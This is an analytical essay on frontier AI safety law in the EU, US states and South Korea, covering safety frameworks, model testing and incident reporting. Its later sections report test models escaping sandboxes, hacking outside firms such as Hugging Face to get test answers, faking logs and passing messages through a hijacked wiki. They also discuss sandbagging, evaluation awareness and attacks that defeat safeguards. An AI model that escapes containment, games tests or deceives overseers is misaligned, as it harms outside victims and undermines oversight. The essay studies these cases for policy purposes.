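These reasons do not justify letting companies avoid numbers altogether. A regulator could require each company to publish its own probability estimate, the highest probability it would accept, and its reasoning, and leave others to compare the figures. Even a rough range would be more useful than a label such as "moderate".

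### How New York dropped its release ban

New York's original ban on releases that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" did not set a numerical limit on risk either, but it would have held a company's release decision to an outside standard, whatever the company's own framework allowed.

The agreement to rewrite the bill was made when the bill was signed on 19 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Lawmakers introduced the amending bill a day before the 2026 session began, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the New York State Senate's final version, a developer only has to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The opening findings still mention developers "taking due care", but none of the new duties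 forbids an unreasonably risky release.

The argument for the ban is that it would have let the Attorney General take the competitor with the 50% tier to court before anybody was hurt. The Attorney General could have argued that releasing the model without a filter was unreasonable, even though the company had followed its framework.

Courts also have ways to judge reasonableness without a fixed limit. One well-known test, from the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a filter costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly probability of a $50 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The expected saving is

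(0.001 − 0.0002) × $50 billion = $40 million

so it would be unreasonable to leave the filter out. If both probabilities were ten times smaller, however, the expected saving would be only $4 million, and the answer would be the opposite.

This calculation also shows why opponents found the ban hard to accept. A developer would have had to predict which probability a court would believe. This is essentially what Hochul meant when she complained that the bill lacked specificity. After a disaster, almost any release might look unreasonable in hindsight. The ban might also have discouraged careful testing, because every worrying result could become evidence against the developer. And a ruling in one state could affect a product used worldwide.

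The fear of being judged in hindsight is reasonable, but doctors and engineers face the same problem. Lawmakers could have reduced the uncertainty by treating compliance with a recognised standard as evidence that a release was reasonable. Instead, they removed the ban, so New York's law, like California's, now depends on the quality of the frameworks companies write.

### How good the published frameworks are

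The quality of companies' frameworks appears to be low. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, set thresholds for pausing development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

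A low score does not mean that a company broke the law, since the criteria are stricter than any of the statutes. The Code requires signatories to search for unlisted risks and to halt development when they judge the risk unacceptable, but the state laws require neither, and none of the regimes requires a number. The study assessed what companies had written rather than what they did, so a company may be more careful in practice than it promises in its framework.

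### Complaints that OpenAI broke its framework

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its framework under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

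OpenAI treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving the company or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts agreed. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

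Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute is about how to read an ambiguous promise. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements, but in the text in AGORA it does not cover a company's failure to follow its framework. A company that honestly misreads its framework might therefore still be in breach. A court might hesitate to penalise OpenAI for following a plausible reading of a document it wrote, but excusing companies for this reason would reward vague drafting. Courts should probably read unclear promises against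 the company that made them, as they often do with standard contracts.

OpenAI could also have amended the framework. Read literally, SB 53 seems to let a company loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish the change up to 30 days after making it. The Attorney General could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes a new one, but the statute does not clearly settle the point.

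A more serious dispute followed in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a test OpenAI was running on them. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw.

Calvin and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. A model can reach it by planning and carrying out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had promised that, at that level, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

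Johnston also acknowledged a possible defence. The framework mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe ones, which give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

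The incident also weakened OpenAI's earlier defence, at least for its newer models. These models had reportedly operated independently for days, so OpenAI could hardly claim that they lacked long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. The incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

Before 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was only a voluntary commitment, as Nolan describes it. But if OpenAI now uses it to comply with SB 53, as the Midas Project assumed in February, then continuing to develop a Critical model without the promised safeguards could violate state law. The Attorney General would first have to prove that the model met OpenAI's own definition of Critical.

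### Would any law have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

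If OpenAI's published framework barred the release of a model with these results, releasing it would have breached SB 53. If the standards were only internal, OpenAI could lawfully have released the model in California, as long as it published an honest summary of its risk assessments and met its other duties. New York's and Illinois's framework duties were not yet in force, and South Korea had not publicly recognised any model as covered by its law.

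New York's original ban might not have settled the matter either, because the Attorney General would still have had to link deception and a tendency to exceed instructions to an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The EU had the strongest claim because OpenAI has signed the Code, which covers loss of control and mentions deception as one of its causes, and the Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act since August. If OpenAI had concluded that the model's systemic risks were unacceptable under its own criteria, the Code would have required it to keep the model off the EU market until it had reduced them. But if OpenAI had judged the same test results acceptable, it could have released the model, and the AI Office would have had to argue afterwards that the judgment was wrong.

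## The duty to test models, and what tests can show

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Most of the duties described so far also depend on test results, because a company cannot place a model in a risk tier or choose safeguards without some measure of what the model can do. The EU requires developers to test their models and to do it well. The US states require a company only to describe the tests it has chosen and then carry them out as described. South Korea falls in between, because its Act requires a risk assessment but leaves the methods to lower-level rules.

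### Which laws require a test

| | Must the developer test? | Required quality | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, including adversarial testing | "State of the art" | AI Office, in full, if the company follows the Code; the public sometimes gets a summary |
| California, New York and Illinois | No particular test, but the company must follow its own framework | None set | The public, in summary |
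| South Korea | Must assess risks | Methods set out in a ministerial notice | The ministry |

In the EU, the duty to test comes from Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Recital 114, which explains the duty's purpose, adds that providers should test in particular before they first place a model on the market, and that the testing may be internal or external. A provider that has not signed the Code of Practice could therefore argue that its own staff's tests are enough, whereas the Code normally requires outside evaluators as well.

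California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a framework to cover capability thresholds but does not name any test or set a minimum standard. It does refer to assessments and their results, so a company that assessed nothing would probably be in breach, but one that relied on a few automated quizzes might not be.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts about the model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains the same information.

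New York and Illinois copied these requirements. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) calls for "standardized, and objective disclosures" in its findings, but gives no common format for reporting a test. The Illinois General Assembly requires machine-readable summaries, which will help researchers collect the results but not compare them if companies have run different tests.

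Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains that companies in South Korea must submit the results of their risk assessments to the science minister. According to the Korean law firm BKL, a ministerial notice specifies methods of assessment and defines risk as the possibility that using a system infringes fundamental rights or endangers public safety. A serious assessment of a frontier model would presumably include tests. But the ministry has not publicly recognised any model as covered, so there is no known submission to show what it would accept.

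### How hard a company has to try

Under the Code, the tests for a company's full assessment before release must meet a standard that Samwald and colleagues divide into three parts. The result must be accurate for the test itself, which requires enough samples and a model that was not trained on the answers. The result must also give evidence of how the model behaves outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce it.

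The company must also draw out everything a model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. At a minimum, it must match the skill of the attackers in its own risk scenarios and give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products. For example, if criminals could connect the model to hacking software, testing it without that software would understate the danger.

The Code describes the resources that testing requires. Evaluators should have access, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal shows little about whether the model could have answered. The Code considers at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods. Teams also need enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers who can find software faults that lower the scores.

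The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this standard with what eight developers reported about their tests. These include cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text a model could generate, and weapons-related tests scored on success within five attempts. Such details can change a score greatly, so a result is hard to interpret without them.

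A company can skip outside evaluators and the public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, score meaningfully higher on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, or have any other known difference that would materially increase the risk.

### The Model Report

The Model Report must include the evidence behind the company's decision to proceed. Samwald and colleagues require:

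- all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation methods
- comparisons with human performance, where these exist
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
- the principles the model is supposed to follow, and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation
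- plans for developing the model over the next six months

The random samples can reveal faults that a summary score would not show. If a software fault had spoiled one test run in five, someone reading five samples would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of seeing at least one spoiled run.

For its most capable models, a company must normally send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is about to replace it. It must also update the report when better evaluation methods cast doubt on the old results. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to obtain access to a model and evaluate it (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so the AI Office doesn't have to rely on the report alone.

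A company could satisfy California's statute with a transparency report that spends a few paragraphs on what it tested, whether the model stayed below its thresholds and who helped with the testing. Many companies voluntarily publish much more in their system cards.

### From a threat to a score

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a dangerous-capability evaluation works and what can go wrong with one. One threat the card covers is that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks.

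Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they choose tasks that need some of the same skills. Anthropic used Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions in which contestants break into deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden piece of text. It also used CyberGym, which has about 1,500 tasks based on real flaws in open-source software. In each task, the model receives a description of a flaw and has to reproduce it. Both tests are easy to score automatically by checking whether the model found the text or triggered the flaw.

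Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the Cybench problems when a problem counted as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. It solved 66% of the CyberGym tasks with one attempt each. The number of attempts can greatly affect a score, because a model with only a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt would solve it at least once in 30 attempts about 96% of the time. Allowing 30 attempts is reasonable when the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but too generous when the first failure sets off an alarm.

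The last step is to draw a conclusion about risk from the scores. Anthropic's framework had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so no score could have moved the model into a higher tier. The company concluded that the model had saturated its cyber tests, meaning that they were now too easy to track further progress. It added that internal testing had revealed abilities the tests did not capture. The scores therefore showed that the model was very good at these tasks, but not how much damage it might help someone do to a defended network.

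### Models that recognise a test

A test is only useful if the model behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models are probably better at telling the two apart.

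Models seem to behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, covert actions such as withholding information fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3. However, the trained models also noted more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

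The Code treats it as a form of deception when a model detects a test and underperforms, and tells companies to minimise this risk. Nobody yet knows how to eliminate it. More realistic tests help, but a better model may also detect smaller differences between a test and the real world.

Tests could miss rare failures even if models never noticed they were being tested. If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a model handling ten million similar requests a day would fail about 30,000 times.

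### Abilities that tests fail to draw out

A model can also score below its real ability, either because the evaluators chose poor tools and instructions or because the model holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute studied whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. One group prepared five models, training some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second group then studied the models' answers, inspected their internal workings and trained them further.

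The second group could not reliably tell which models were deliberately underperforming. Further training on a correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes raised the other models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

This result is more encouraging for dangerous-capability tests than it looks. A regulator assessing whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs to know the highest score a determined attacker could get from it, whatever the reason for the earlier low score. Further training can help find that score, but it is less useful for judging whether the model can be trusted, which depends on why it underperformed.

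The experimenters deliberately made the models sandbag, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary models do. Mundane causes, such as a broken tool or too little time, may explain more low scores in practice than sandbagging does.

### Benchmarks that become too easy

Many tests are useful only for a short time. In 2023, Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of difficult science questions. People who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, and the best GPT-4-based system they tested scored 39%. By 2025, leading models scored above 85%. At that level, most of the remaining mistakes may come from unclear questions or wrong answer keys, and the test can barely distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

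Benchmark ceilings matter for the Code's exemption for similarly safe models. If the old model and the new one both score 100% on a benchmark, the new model has not scored higher, even if it is far more capable. A company could not honestly rely on such a comparison, because the Code requires benchmarks to be at least state of the art and because known differences between the models also count. But the AI Office will have to check companies' choice of benchmarks as well as their scores.

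Evaluators can write harder tests, but these cost more. A task that takes a model several days is expensive to build and run, and few people are qualified to write or grade it. Companies also have to keep the answers out of training data, which is more difficult once a test is public.

### The gap between a score and real harm

Two biology studies show that a good exam result can mislead. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. This result does not establish that anyone with access to o3 has better help than an expert could give.

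In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to AI models helps novices with laboratory work. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them harmless tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, or about four people versus five.

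The trial weakens the case for using exam scores to measure danger, but it does not show that the danger is small. With so few successes in either group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and today's models are much stronger.

A company that defines its risk tiers by exam questions might put a model in the high tier, while a company that uses a laboratory trial might put the same model in a lower one. The Code mentions both methods as examples and does not rank them. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but they take months, and a company may release another model before it has the results.

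### How strong are the safeguards?

The Code requires companies to test their safeguards against deliberate attacks, and to test them more thoroughly the more the release decision depends on them. If a company considers its biology model acceptable only because of a filter, it should put most of its effort into testing that filter.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) examined companies' figures on prompt injection, an attack that uses specific inputs to get around a model's safeguards. The success rate had fallen over time, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. A company could then truthfully describe the same safeguard as stopping about 93% of attempts or only about half of attackers who make ten attempts.

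Test results also depend on how good the attackers are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks tried, but they were a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

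When a red team fails to break a safeguard, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how skilled the team was, how much time it had and how many attempts it made. Bengio and colleagues found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because companies replace models so quickly that researchers have little time to study them under realistic conditions.

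### What "state of the art" can mean

Laws have used the phrase "state of the art" for decades without preventing technology from advancing. German courts distinguish three levels: methods that most practitioners accept, more advanced methods that have proved workable, and whatever the latest science shows to be necessary. The Federal Constitutional Court discussed these levels in its 1978 Kalkar decision on a nuclear reactor, and accepted that a legislature may leave such a standard open so that safety requirements can keep up with scientific knowledge.

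Samwald and colleagues similarly distinguish "best practice", the methods that providers of these models accept as the best, from the "state of the art", the forefront of research and technology beyond that. A company therefore cannot defend a weak test just by showing that its competitors use it too. But the company may use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

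Article 55 requires protocols that are both standardised and state of the art. These requirements are hard to meet together because a protocol usually becomes standardised after years of wide use, and by then a frontier model may score near the maximum on it. The most workable reading is probably that companies should standardise how they run and report tests, such as how many attempts they allow and what tools they provide, while changing the tasks as models improve.

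If nobody can reliably rule out sandbagging, a company can use the best available techniques and still not know whether its model is more capable than the results suggest. The company would have met the standard for testing, but it should not treat the results as proof of safety. The Code's safety margin is meant to account for this kind of uncertainty.

Someone also has to decide what counts as the forefront at a given moment. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked for continuing guidance from the AI Office. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and his work includes model testing. In a dispute, the fair comparison would be with the methods available when the company ran its tests, because otherwise every new paper could turn an old evaluation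 into a breach.

### Technical standards

Europe still has no harmonised standard for testing models with systemic risk. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A standard for a hiring tool, for example, would be of limited use here because it would not cover how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

The Code says that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its requirements, but existing standards are mostly about organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how a company should manage its AI work, including who is responsible and how it reviews problems. The AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year by the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary and similarly general, so a company could follow both and still run a poor biology test.

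Frameworks under the US state laws have to cover the use of standards, so a good testing standard would quickly matter there too. For now, the substitutes are companies' own methods, public benchmarks, and procedures developed by government institutes and specialist evaluators. In South Korea, the ministry has released guidelines on advanced AI safety, according to the International Trade Administration.

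### Are testing duties premature?

The choice between regulating too early and too late also applies to testing. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls this choice an "evidence dilemma", as Inside Privacy notes. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted an earlier version of the warning in its analysis of SB 53.

Critics of early testing duties can cite most of the evidence above. If models recognise tests, benchmarks become less informative over time and scores do not predict harm, a legal duty may produce expensive paperwork and false confidence. Companies may also train their models for the tests that regulators expect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that few independent evaluators are able to assess frontier models. A duty to run routine tests could take them away from research into better tests.

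Supporters reply that the evidence will not appear without a duty to test, because companies have the strongest models before anyone else does and can otherwise choose which results to publish. Even flawed tests have affected decisions. In 2025, three developers added safeguards after tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. Tests can be useful without proving that a model is safe, since one clear demonstration of a dangerous ability is good evidence that the ability exists.

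The supporters of required testing have the better argument, but it applies much more strongly to the EU's duty than to the American one. The AI Office will receive full results and samples from several companies and can compare them, while the states will mostly receive summaries of tests that each company designed for itself. But outside researchers will learn little from the EU's evidence if the AI Office doesn't release it, because companies may remove sensitive details from the summaries they publish.

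None of the laws specifically requires evidence on whether high test scores lead to real harm, which is the most obvious gap. The Code lists trials with human volunteers as only one possible method, and a single company has little reason to pay for a large trial that might reflect badly on its product. The AI Office could encourage companies to fund a trial jointly, since the Code already recommends that they share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

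## Reporting incidents, and whether the laws reach unreleased models

In the best-known AI accidents of 2026, models taking part in hacking tests broke into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic each publicly disclosed such breaches in July, but it is doubtful whether any of the five regimes required them to tell a regulator. California defines reportable incidents too narrowly to cover most of what happened. The EU's definition is broader, but the AI Act may not apply to a model before its release.

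### What developers have to report

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including cyberattacks and the theft of its weights, and sets a deadline for each kind of incident.

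SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", as the law firm O’Melveny explains. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

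Only the last kind can apply when nobody has been harmed. A single injury is enough when it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. The other two kinds depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

New York and Illinois use the same term as California and largely follow its definition, but they give developers less time to report. Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act sets no deadline for reporting a safety incident. The closest equivalent is the draft notice's one-month limit for reporting a material change.

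| Regime | Incident | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
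| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| New York (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois (not yet in force) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
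| South Korea | Safety incident involving a covered system | None in Article 32 | Ministry of Science and ICT, as part of the company's risk management results |

The EU periods start when the provider learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The first report can be short. While the incident remains unresolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For providers that have not signed the Code, the only timing rule is the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

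California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, this duty applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a safety framework. The report can be brief. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says it includes the nature and date of the incident. The developer must also state whether the incident was connected with internal use of a model.

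### What the public learns

The public sees very little of these incident reports. EU reports go only to the authorities. California also keeps its reports out of the public records, although Davis Wright Tremaine notes that officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary of reported incidents each year. But so few companies train frontier models that readers could easily guess which one had a serious incident. If the office removes enough detail to prevent this, the summary may be of little use to anyone trying to avoid a similar incident.

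KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that ordinary data protection law in California requires a hacked company to reveal a data breach, but the state does not require the company whose AI did the hacking to make an equivalent public disclosure. After an attack by a test model, the victim may therefore have to disclose more than the developer.

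### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. By its own account, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined them to an isolated environment. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its testing. Hugging Face described the breach publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI did so on 21 July.

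OpenAI published a longer technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had also entered other outside environments, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

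METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators had agreed to study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. They had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

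Which models were involved matters legally. OpenAI first identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July, and "an even more capable pre-release model". By 29 July, OpenAI had said that it had not intended any of the models that breached Hugging Face for public release (Fortune, 2026).

### Anthropic and the three organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model entered an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest was in April.

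Each model's task was to find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network. Each was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, its written reasoning showed that it had realised the system was real, but this didn't make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, then used credentials taken from one of them to enter a security company's systems. It had considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation. The third model, an internal research model, broke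 into one company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had false information about where they were. The distinction is useful to engineers but makes little difference under the reporting rules, which depend mostly on the harm rather than on why the model caused it. Anthropic's description also fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because that model continued after it had recognised where it really was.

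Meta disclosed a similar problem soon afterwards, and on 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### The case that the AI Act does not apply

The duties in Article 55 apply only to providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls "placing on the market" a broad notion because it covers the first time a company makes a model available, commercially or not. But a company that lets only its own testers use a model has not made it available in this sense.

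Article 2(8) goes further and exempts research, testing and development activity on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reads this as leaving everything before deployment outside the Act, from early experiments to the last stage of training. In its view, the exemption ends when a company starts using a system internally, but it is uncertain how this applies to general-purpose models.

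The lawyer Zhang Ying gives the fullest version of the companies' argument in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Zhang argues that the definitions of a model, a provider and placing on the market together exclude unreleased models from Chapter V, because lawmakers had a finished product in mind. On this reading, a laboratory could train and test a dangerous model for years without being subject to any of the systemic-risk duties.

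Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made a similar point to Soares. He described the AI Act as product legislation and said that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a company releases a model.

Companies can also reasonably question whether the Act covers models they keep outside the EU. If OpenAI tests a model on its own servers in the United States and never offers it to anyone in Europe, the model's only connection with the EU may be the damage it does there. The Act regulates access to the EU market, which OpenAI would not have sought for that model.

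Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, in which the company gathers data on how the system performs its intended task. Neither company had planned such a trial, so a court would have to read the phrase more broadly to include an escape, even one involving Hugging Face's real systems.

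### The case that it does

The European Commission told Soares that the duties apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The text supports this position in several places.

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Under Recital 115, a provider should report an incident if "the development or use of the model" causes it. Recitals create no duties by themselves, but EU courts use them to interpret the articles. These references to development suggest that the Act does not exempt everything before release.

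The companies can answer that the word "development" still has a purpose even if the duties begin on the release date, because how a developer trains a model can create risks that appear only after release.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines provide a second argument, because they treat all further training that follows from the same large pre-training run as part of one model's life, whether it happens before or after release. An internal research model may therefore legally be a version of a model that the company already sells. If the main OpenAI model came from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could not easily claim that it was a separate model that never reached the market.

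Both companies have also signed the Code, which commits them to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. The Code cannot extend the Act, so this does not settle whether the Act covers unreleased models. But a signatory that now argues for the narrow reading would have to explain why it agreed to the broader one.

The Commission seems to have a good case that the law covers any model a company has released or later releases, but a weak case for a model that is never released. Anthropic is more exposed than OpenAI in one respect, because only one of its three models was an internal research model. If any of the runs with the other two came after their release, the exemption would not cover those runs.

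The narrow reading would oddly exempt a developer from reporting what a model does in the laboratory, even if the developer keeps it there because it is too dangerous to sell. Courts tend to avoid interpretations that defeat a law's purpose, but they also hesitate to ignore an explicit exemption.

### Would the incidents have been serious enough?

If the Act did apply, the Hugging Face breach and the three Claude incidents would probably fall into the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline. Anthropic identified all three Claude incidents by 24 July, so a report would have been due by 29 July, the day before it published its account. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 27 July, the day Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, and California's 15-day deadline on 8 August.

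A provider could still object that the Act's definition has no category for cybersecurity breaches, and that the Code cannot add one. On that reading, the incident would qualify only if it caused serious harm to property or infringed fundamental rights. Several hundred rows of data might be enough if they contained personal information.

A third episode falls outside even the Code's categories. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had treated the episode as misalignment rather than a security incident.

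Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI defended its silence by arguing that developers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment". The Next Web objects that OpenAI accepted such a standard when it signed the Code, but concedes that a disused wiki full of machine-written posts does not fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories. The incident involved no theft, and nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm.

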